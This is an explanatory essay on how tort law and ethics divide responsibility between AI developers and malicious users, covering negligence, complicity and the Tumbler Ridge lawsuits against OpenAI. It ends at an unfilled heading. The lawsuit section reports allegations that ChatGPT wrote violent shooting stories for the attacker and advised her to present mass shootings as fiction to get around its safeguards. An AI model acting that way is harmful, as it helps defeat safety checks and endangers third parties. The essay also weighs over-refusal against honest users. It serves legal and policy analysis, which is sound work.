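# What General-Purpose AI Developers Owe When Users Mean Harm: How Law and Ethics Divide Responsibility

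## Who is involved and what a duty of care is

A general-purpose AI model is a program, such as a large language model, that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many different products. Most people use these models to write, study or program, but some use them to commit fraud or break into computers. Courts and legislators then have to decide who is responsible for the harm: the person who gave the instructions, the company that trained the model, or another company that put the model into a product. American law on this question is new. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners whose "Restatements" summarize the law for courts, announced a project on AI liability in 2024. Its lead drafter, Mark Geistfeld, said then that there was too little case law to restate, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.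 The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still in draft when the project's advisers met in June 2026.

Legitimate and malicious users can send an AI coding assistant the same request. For example, a security tester hired by the owner of a cold-storage warehouse pastes in the software that runs the doors and asks the assistant to find the weak points and write a program that opens the doors. A thief at another warehouse with the same software sends the same words. The tester reports the flaw and the owner repairs it, while the thief opens the doors at night, steals a vanload of stock and leaves the rest to thaw. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes nearly this case in announcing a program for security professionals, where it says the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone patching software or from someone preparing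 an attack.

### Who sees and controls what

Four parties are involved. The developer, which European law calls the provider, trains and releases the model. The deployer builds the model into its own product, here the coding assistant. The user gives the instructions. The third party, here the owner of the robbed warehouse, neither made nor used the model. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

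What the developer knows about the user depends on how it releases the model. Under hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and everyone else reaches it through a website or a programming interface. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, this lets the developer watch for suspicious requests, ask for proof of age or profession, correct the model's behavior and cut off an account. The deployer knows its own customers' accounts and writes the standing instructions the model works under, but neither it nor the developer can observe a user's intent.

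Identity checks narrow the gap somewhat. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* page asks security professionals for identification and a description of their work before OpenAI gives them its most capable models for security tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this will not stop all misuse, and its terms make the user responsible for staying within lawful, authorized work. Those terms bind OpenAI and its customer, but not the warehouse owner, who never signed them.

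Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, gives the deployer more control. A hospital might fine-tune a model to recognize rare diseases. If this happens on the developer's own system, the developer can still inspect the altered model and withdraw it. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and the developer will notice only if it checks.

With an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, stresses that no one can recall the downloaded copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy and can remove its safeguards through further training. The developer also can't make anyone install a correction.

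Developers of open-weight models have nearly all their influence before release. One promising measure at that stage is removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists later tampering about ten times as well as defenses added after training, though the model may lose some useful skills. Testing before release has limits because, as Ramakrishnan notes, users often discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only once they have it. Some developers take a middle course and give a powerful model first to selected parties, such as the operators of critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

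### The steps of a negligence claim

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation outside any contract. Negligence, its most general branch, makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. A claimant, such as the robbed owner suing the developer, must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

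The owner must first show that the developer owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Modern courts define this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks, and in most cases nobody disputes that it exists. Under an old exception, people ordinarily have no duty to stop a third person from doing harm, unless, for example, they have custody of that person or have made the danger worse. The developer will argue that, under this exception, it had no duty to stop thieves.

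Next, the owner must prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonably prudent developer would have. Not knowing a common technique is no excuse, and neither is following industry custom when the industry lags behind acceptable precautions. But a developer need not adopt research that is not yet well established. The owner would ask whether the developer tested the model's skill at break-ins before release, and whether the developer had any way to notice requests for help with them. Because AI methods change so fast, Choi suggests that a looser standard may suit the field, under which courts would judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors. Developers' own practices would then largely determine whether there was a breach, and the owner would still have to prove the other steps.

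To prove factual cause, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model without careful testing or effective safeguards, and a criminal who uses it to build a computer worm they could not otherwise have built. The example assumes that the criminal needed the model, which a real claimant would struggle to prove. A real criminal might have found a flaw to exploit unaided or with a rival's model, and OpenAI itself expects many models with such skills to be widely available soon, some of them open-weight. A victim may never even learn that AI was involved.

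Proximate cause excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable to blame on the defendant, and the issue here is the thief's own decision. Damage is easy to show because spoiled stock is damaged property. If the thief had only jammed the doors and cost the owner a week's business, many courts would dismiss the claim because the loss was purely economic.

### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

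Lawyers call the thief's decision an intervening act, a later free choice by someone else that may end the first actor's legal responsibility. American tort scholars disagree about how often it should. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the dispute with a train accident. An engineer neglects to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless driver bumps a stopped car onto the tracks, and the train kills the person inside, who would have escaped if the horn had sounded. Under the older approach, courts looked for the final cause of the death, which was the driver's carelessness, and excused the engineer. Under Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, courts instead consider whether the death resulted from one of the risks that made the engineer's silence careless. It did, so the engineer and the driver are both liable, and a jury divides the damages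 between them.

Some acts still break the chain of causation under this test. If a manufacturing defect stalls a car on railroad tracks and an enraged train engineer deliberately hits it, the carmaker is not liable, because murder by train is not among the risks that make bad manufacturing careless. In the warehouse theft, by contrast, the thief's crime does not end the claim against the developer, because break-ins are the very reason to worry about a model that writes break-in programs. van der Merwe and colleagues likewise describe a modern trend under which only unforeseeable misuse cuts off liability, and they add that the companies' own public warnings about misuse make it harder to call unforeseeable. Developers can still dispute what they could foresee about a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, facing a suit over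 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement describes the law its drafters want rather than the law courts apply. They cite many cases in which judges stopped the claim early, often by finding no duty. An Indiana court refused to hold a mobile-phone company responsible for a distracted driver. A Texas court found that a carmaker need not tell its dealers to turn away incompetent drivers, and a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertilizer manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. Even when an owner leaves the keys in a car and a thief then injures someone with it, roughly twice as many states bar the victim's claim against the owner as allow it, a count Goldberg and Zipursky take from the Restatement's own notes.

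The Restatement also allows such rulings. Comment h to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, concerns shops that sell cars and firearms. Some buyers will foreseeably misuse these goods, but selling them is an ordinary and socially accepted trade, and the drafters thought it "troublesome" to let juries decide, claim by claim, whether a shop should have screened its customers. In their view, judges should first consider, as a matter of public policy, whether any duty exists. Judges who have done so have held, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether a buyer has a valid license. The comment leaves judges to decide the question for each category of claim rather than exempting all sellers, and the answer for general-purpose models may differ from state to state, as it has for guns.

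One well-established exception is negligent entrustment. A person who controls a dangerous thing, almost always a car or a gun, must not let someone they know to be unfit use it. The duty comes from continuing control, so most states that have considered the point hold that an outright sale ends it. By that reasoning, a hosted model is closer to a lent car, since the developer can withdraw it at any time, and an open-weight release is closer to a sale. The analogy is weaker on knowledge, because someone who lends a car has usually met the borrower, while the developer has only a few lines of text. Awkwardly, it would also put more legal risk on a developer that keeps control and watches its users than on one that gives the model away.

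### Four ways to divide responsibility

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, as do people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. The warehouse owner would still have to prove causation and damage, but not that the developer's testing was inadequate. Courts extend the rule to an "abnormally dangerous" activity after weighing factors such as the size of the risk and how far care can reduce it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, though courts seldom add activities to this category and usually will not apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Choi makes the best argument for strict liability, that the party that knows most about reducing a danger must use that knowledge or pay. The argument fails if developers do not know how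 to prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Ramakrishnan objects that the rule is too broad. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner went on to rob a digital wallet, strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model had only taught programming. Product liability, which covers harm from a design defect, a manufacturing defect or inadequate warnings, mixes strict and fault-based liability, and most states have yet to settle whether software is a product.

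These rules, together with the power of legislatures to override them, leave four allocations.

| Who answers for the harm | What the warehouse owner must prove against the developer | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | No proof is enough | Phone companies and distracted drivers |
| The developer, for lack of care | Every step of a negligence claim | The general rule for conduct that creates a risk of physical harm |
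| The developer, regardless of care | Cause and damage | Explosives and wild animals |
| The user, because a statute shields the developer | No proof is enough, or, if the shield has conditions, that the developer broke one | The 2005 federal law protecting gun makers |

The first and last rows both leave the owner with a claim against the thief, who may be impossible to find and is probably unable to pay what a court awards. The difference is that a legislature can ask for something in return for immunity. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and later supported by OpenAI, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" on two conditions. PPC Land reports that one condition is that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a careless developer could still be protected if it met the other. Experts told Fortune (2026)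 in April that the bill was a weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, backed a rival bill in the same legislature that would require a public safety plan and make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The deployer complicates all four rows. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications built for particular customers, which would shift liability from the developer to the company that made the coding assistant. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible for developers never to be liable for foreseeable misuse, but accepts that courts may need to limit developers' duty with some care.

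Each allocation determines who pays for the thawed stock. It also changes how much a developer gains from taking precautions months earlier, when it can still test the model for dangerous skills, take harmful material out of the training data or restrict access. The recurring question in the lawsuits and statutes that follow is which of the four allocations makes those precautions worthwhile for the developer.

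## Moral responsibility for what other people do with a tool

A legislature can shield a careless developer from every lawsuit without making the carelessness acceptable, so the moral question has to be answered separately from the legal one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and then how much would be fatal. The sender might be a nurse, a crime novelist or a parent whose child has opened the medicine cabinet. As with the warehouse software, someone with a criminal purpose, such as poisoning a relative, could send exactly the same words.

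### The user's free choice

The case for blaming the poisoner alone rests on the idea that people's free choices are their own. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known legal form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The rule applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not working together. The criminal law scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1989 that only the last person to choose freely, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. Williams required that person to be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they were doing and under no pressure from the first person. The poisoner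 meets all these conditions.

Blaming the chatbot's maker for the murder would treat the murderer as a mechanism that the maker set going. By the same reasoning, chemistry teachers would be to blame when students used their lessons to harm people. Ordinary judgment also seems to trace the harm to the person who chose it. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds support in experimental psychology for two of Hart and Honoré's principles, that people pick out voluntary choices and abnormal events as causes. The principle about abnormal events could count against some developers, because releasing a well-tested model is now ordinary conduct, but releasing a powerful one with no testing would be abnormal.

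The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule about free choice in a 2007 heroin case, *Kennedy (No 2)*. Kennedy supplied a filled syringe to a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the man made a voluntary and informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving the next dose is an odd model of free choice. The same doubt applies to the painkiller question when the user is a child or in a suicidal crisis, and the argument that the user alone is responsible is much weaker when the user is also the one who dies.

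Courts do not follow the rule consistently either. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the gunman can still be guilty of the killing, even though the officer fired deliberately. In *Wallace*, a woman disfigured a former lover with acid. After months in a coma and then constant pain, the man obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge stopped the murder charge, but the Court of Appeal sent it to the jury, which had to decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that the man would end his life. The jury convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that a later free choice is one factor among several, along with the first person's intentions and what that person could foresee. The last two factors point in opposite directions for the developer of a general-purpose model, which does not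 intend harm but can foresee that some users will do it.

### Helping with someone else's wrong

Even Glanville Williams made an exception for accomplices, who share the blame for a crime that another person commits. Philosophers call this complicity. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are responsible for a wrong they intentionally join in, even if their own part made no difference. His example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single crew affected the outcome. On this account, a programmer who knowingly tunes a model for a gang of fraudsters is complicit in the fraud. The account is harder to apply to the maker of a general-purpose model, who shares no project with the poisoner.

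*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, argues that people can be complicit in a wrong without sharing its purpose, if they knew or should have known that they were contributing to it. Their blame grows with the gravity of the wrong, the size of their contribution and how much they knew. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be justified. One of their cases is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, in camps that some of the killers controlled. An agency that stayed helped the killers to some degree, but leaving would have abandoned the other refugees.

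A developer is in a somewhat similar position, since it knows that some of its users will do harm but usually does not know which ones. It is less culpable than someone who sells poison to a customer who has announced a murder, but it is not entirely innocent. The words "should have known" matter here, because without them a developer could avoid blame by never testing what its model can do. Ramakrishnan worries about a similar effect in tort law, where the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

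People who design dangerous technology may also have special duties. The philosopher John Forge argues in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research is wrong because a weapon is a means of doing harm. He also argues that a weapon's design outlasts the war that seemed to justify it, so the designer cannot know that only people with good reasons will use it. Most of Forge's argument does not apply to a general-purpose model, because it is not designed to do harm. His point about lasting designs does apply to open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies, and to closed models whose parameters are stolen. Ramakrishnan counts poor protection against theft among the ways a developer creates a risk of misuse.

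### "Someone else would have released it"

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams published the classic example of the defense that someone else would do it anyway. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only results count, George should accept, and he might slow the work down. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to stop others from doing.

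The defense that users could get the same help elsewhere holds when the help adds nothing. The safe daily limit for a painkiller is on the package, so a chatbot that repeats it gives a poisoner no advantage. The defense is much weaker for a new ability that few other models have. If one company holds back, a rival may release a similar model six months later, but owners of vulnerable software can use that time to fix it. The rival may also take more care. If the defense were always accepted, two companies could each use the other to excuse a release that neither would have defended alone.

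Even if a developer correctly predicts that rivals would release a similar model anyway, that would excuse only its decision to release. It would not justify skipping testing or safeguards, which a developer can provide whatever its competitors do. The exception is an open-weight release when equally capable open models are already available, because a determined criminal will pick the model with the weakest protection. Even then, safeguards can stop a casual or impulsive user.

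### "Most users are honest"

Most users are honest, and their interests count. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes more account of the benefits AI models bring to people other than their developers. But the share of honest users alone does not determine a developer's responsibility.

Suppose a million people ask the same question and one in a thousand of them wants to kill someone. If a full answer lets one in a hundred of those would-be killers succeed where they would otherwise have failed, it causes ten deaths. If it also saves each honest person three minutes, the total gain is a little under six years, spread over 999,000 people. Refusing is clearly better, even though 99.9% of the people asking are harmless. But if the would-be killers could have found the same information on a product's packaging, the answer causes no additional deaths, and the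 honest users should have it.

These numbers are invented, and a developer rarely knows the real ones. But the calculation shows that, besides honest users, the defense needs the possible harm to be small, the answer to add little to what a wrongdoer could do anyway, or honest people to gain a great deal from it. For example, a parent who has to decide quickly whether to take a child to hospital gains far more than three minutes.

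### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat a user's intentions

Anthropic asks its model Claude to use a version of this reasoning. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the document that Anthropic uses in training to describe the values and behavior it wants from Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat a reply as a policy toward everyone who might plausibly send the same message, though the company warns that Claude's replies may not always live up to the document.

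By this reasoning, Claude should tell anyone who asks the painkiller's safe daily limit. Refusing would protect nobody and might lead to accidental overdoses. The people who ask how much is fatal are a more worrying mix. A good reply could explain that an overdose may do serious damage before the person feels ill, and tell the sender to call a poison center immediately if someone has taken too much. That would help the frightened parent more than a number would. Few honest people would ask how to hide a fatal amount in a relative's tea, and the novelist can write that scene without an accurate recipe.

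The sender might falsely add that they are a nurse. Under the constitution, a person who gets help by lying bears at least part of the responsibility for the harm that follows. This fits Hart and Honoré's insistence on informed choice. English judges have discussed a weak swimmer who enters the sea because a supposed friend falsely promises to help if anything goes wrong. The lie changes what the swimmer has agreed to do, just as the sender's lie changes what the helper has agreed to do.

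This excuse has limits. Claiming to be a nurse is easy, and many poisoners will do it once they learn that it works. A helper who believes an unlikely story about a deadly request has also been careless. Anthropic decides how readily Claude trusts strangers and knows that people lie to chatbots, so a lie may excuse the model's reply more fully than it excuses the company. Anthropic also does not rely on Claude's judgment alone. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), it monitors use, blocks some replies as they are produced and can suspend people it suspects of breaking its rules.

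OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above those of deployers, whom OpenAI calls developers, and deployers above users. Under it, models follow users' requests unless they conflict with a higher-ranked instruction or fall into a category that requires a refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the hierarchy basically unchanged and contrasts the spec's rules for action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution.

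The revision does give the model more room to interpret what users mean. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and other context should inform that understanding. A user who had spent the previous hour describing hatred for a stepfather would presumably get a more guarded answer about fatal doses than one who had been asking about nursing exams.

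For the painkiller, the two companies' approaches probably lead to similar answers. OpenAI's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, rule out helping with acts of violence. They also promise ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which would naturally cover a safe daily limit. The 2025 document also treats wrong medicine doses separately, as model errors rather than harmful instructions. If an honest parent asks for the safe limit and the model gives a dangerous number, there is no malicious user to share the blame with the developer.

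### What honest users can object to

The nurse can fairly complain that she has done nothing wrong, yet the chatbot withholds information because of what strangers might do with it. Such caution is hardest on people who have no doctor to ask. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. It said this would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The revised Spec also warns against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it wants its model to help users reflect on a choice they may regret, without deciding for them. This argument is strong when users risk only their own interests, such as by sending an angry email. It applies much less to the relative whose tea the poisoner is preparing, because the relative has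 not chosen anything.

A precaution that applies to everyone also need not imply suspicion of anyone. Since 1998 Britain has limited how much paracetamol shops can sell in one pack, and a customer with a headache does not take this as an accusation. The nurse would have more reason to feel insulted if the chatbot questioned her motives or lectured her about poisoning. The chatbot treats her better if it gives a short reply that leaves out one figure and tells her where to find it.

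Developers can also take more care when the possible harm is more severe. Most requests, including the one about the daily limit, need no check. Where the danger is greater, a developer can give a weaker form of help instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to its next-most-capable model. For the most dangerous abilities, developers can refuse everyone or ask users to prove who they are. Either approach burdens some honest people, and the developer owes them a reason to think the danger is real. Anthropic or OpenAI would struggle to give the nurse such a reason for withholding a figure she could find in any pharmacology textbook.

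## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: what a developer must do about a dangerous user

In the warehouse theft and the poisoning, the developer knew nothing about the user, but OpenAI had closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, and judges will have to decide what a developer owes to third parties once it has reason to think that a particular user is dangerous.

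### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI does not dispute that it flagged Van Rootselaar's account, that employees debated whether to tell the police, and that the company decided against it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned.

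The two sides disagree about how OpenAI reached its decision. The plaintiffs allege that its automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. They make the claims about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning that they believe them but cannot yet prove them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and denies that public relations played any role. In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report. Internal documents could settle that, but the plaintiffs can generally demand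 them only if their claims survive OpenAI's attempts to have the claims dismissed.

Seven families sued OpenAI on April 29, 2026. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2, and the government of British Columbia sued later that month. All filed in federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and all accuse the company of negligence. The victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim that has its own demanding legal standard.

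Other allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote. Mark Stacey's wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant who died. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) reports his allegation that in the months before the attack ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories in which Van Rootselaar shot people, including a child and visitors to a mall. Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present mass shootings as fiction to get around its safeguards. Developers can change what a model writes through training and testing before release, but most of the legal argument so far has been about the later decision of whether employees call the police.

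### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI first argues that the cases belong in Canada. An American court can decline a case that another country's courts are much better placed to hear. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel anyone to testify. The plaintiffs can answer that they are suing over OpenAI's own decision. British Columbia, whose interests OpenAI invokes, also weakens the argument by choosing to sue in California. The choice of country could matter a great deal because Canadian judges do not have to follow American precedents on the duty to warn, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

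OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company made this argument weeks before a less heavily redacted version of its motion became public on December 7. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

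In the same motion, OpenAI defends ChatGPT's behavior, saying that it refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that, after a series of cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

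These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they don't show how many violent requests ChatGPT granted. They may also help the plaintiffs, because very few users are refused 1,800 times and urged to seek help 500 times, and a company that kept count could have noticed her. The fall in use is better evidence for OpenAI because it weakens the link between ChatGPT's answers and the shooting, but it has little bearing on OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police.

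In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret in full but allowed narrow redactions, mainly of instructions for making weapons. The ruling settles neither argument. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley found that the company had not shown the act applied to ChatGPT. That finding could also matter to the duty to warn, since a company might otherwise claim that privacy law prevented it from warning anyone. Even where the act applies, it lets companies disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

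### The rule for psychotherapists

The therapist's duty that OpenAI disclaims comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that Poddar needed confinement and notified the campus police. The officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from Tarasoff and let him go. Nobody warned her or her family, and Poddar killed her.

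People ordinarily have no duty to control what others do or to warn those in danger, but the court applied an exception for someone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The clinicians had such a relationship with Poddar because he was their patient, so it did not matter that they had never met Tarasoff. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning them is one way to do so, and telling the police may be another.

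The campus police had questioned Poddar and released him, but the court held that they were not liable because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

The decision remains controversial, partly because it requires therapists to break confidences. Still, by Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to, and four recognize no such duty. California put its rule into a statute in 1985. Therapists there can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

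### Does the rule fit a chatbot company?

OpenAI's position is strongest on whether it has a special relationship with its users. A therapist examines and treats a limited number of patients, while OpenAI provides software to millions of people, most of whom no employee will ever hear about. Lior thinks the rule could still extend to AI companies, because they may have special knowledge of the dangers that particular users pose. Technology companies also owe their users weaker confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a duty to warn would break fewer promises. That weakens one objection to the duty, but it does not show that the company has a relationship that creates it. The campus police also knew about Poddar's threat and had some power over him, yet they owed Tarasoff no duty.

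The plaintiffs can reply that the police met Poddar briefly, while ChatGPT exchanged messages with Van Rootselaar for months. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also rejects the comparison with a search engine. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," Edelson told reporters, according to Claims Journal. If that is true, OpenAI did more than overhear a threat, because its own product made the danger worse. Making a danger worse is a separate exception, covered in the first section, to the rule that people need not stop others from doing harm.

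The next requirement is that the company determined, or should have determined, that the user was dangerous. Even trained clinicians predict violence poorly, and a moderator has only the text of some chats. Chatbot moderation is also not an established profession with standards a court could apply. Lior nonetheless considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward, because software flagged the conversations and people then read them. If the investigators judged the threat credible, OpenAI made the determination itself. Its main defense would then be that the danger was not immediate. The attack came eight months later, which suggests OpenAI may have been right about that. But *Tarasoff* requires only that the danger be serious, while OpenAI's threshold also required it to be immediate.

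The plaintiffs' greatest difficulty may be showing that there was an identifiable victim. Nobody has publicly reported that Van Rootselaar named a target in the conversations OpenAI reviewed in 2025. Some courts ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the threat and the victim. *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) involved a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood if he was released. The county released him and he killed a child, but the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A threat against the only secondary school in a small town would be much more specific, but the plaintiffs would need evidence that Van Rootselaar had made one.

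There is a good argument for relaxing the identifiable-victim requirement when the warning would go to the police. The court in *Thompson* reasoned partly that a general warning to a neighborhood would do little good. A report to the RCMP would not have needed a victim's name, because it would have identified the person making the threats.

Finally, the company must take reasonable care to protect the victim. OpenAI closed the account, but that stopped ChatGPT from helping Van Rootselaar only until she opened another one, and it did not alert anyone near her that she might be dangerous. A report to the police might not have saved anyone either. In Tarasoff, the campus police knew about Poddar and released him. To prove factual cause, the plaintiffs must show that the RCMP would probably have done something in the summer of 2025 that prevented an attack in February 2026.

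### The reward for not looking

The main objection to a duty like this is that it applies only once a company knows about the danger. OpenAI faces its most damaging allegations because it had systems that flagged violent conversations and employees who read them. A company without such employees could truthfully say it didn't know. Lior warns that an overly broad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring entirely.

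A duty to warn could also produce too much monitoring. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal troubles, and many write violent things without meaning them. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a killing, and the company catches nine of them and wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of the others. Even with that remarkable accuracy, the police would receive about 10,000 reports about harmless people along with the nine correct ones. Some of those reported would be novelists, and others would be in distress and might stop confiding in anyone. Lior adds that governments could misuse the information. In some cases, the reports might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches and can apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf.

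Lior argues that courts would probably reject willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding knowledge of a danger, now that there is clear evidence of serious harm. *Tarasoff* supports this, because it covers therapists who should have recognized a danger as well as those who did. But a company can see less without deliberately avoiding the truth. Lior expects that companies under such a duty would block their staff from reading conversations unless automated systems flag them. Each company would then decide how easily a conversation triggers a flag. A court that wanted to prevent evasion would have to judge whether that setting was reasonable, and might compare it with other developers' settings.

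The lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google in March 2026 shows how much depends on what counts as knowledge. Gavalas killed himself after what his father describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives. Companies will have a reason to hire more reviewers or flag less if a flag counts as knowledge even when nobody reads it, and a reason to leave flags unread if only human review counts. The best rule for users would make companies responsible for reviewing serious flags within a reasonable time and let courts examine a suspicious lack of flags.

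Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues in Bond's report that letting AI companies regulate themselves is risky and that the law should require them to report violent threats. A statute could set the same threshold for every company, but it would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, or companies could still avoid the duty by not looking for threats. Like negligent entrustment, such a duty would apply to developers that keep control of their models but not to open-weight releases.

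Lior would start with a narrow duty limited to conversations that automated systems have flagged. That seems right for Tumbler Ridge, where reporting would have done little further harm to privacy because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations. But a narrow duty would leave developers with little reason to make the model itself safer, because a company could let its chatbot write violent fantasies for a troubled teenager and still meet its obligation by reporting the teenager.

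### Two other killings

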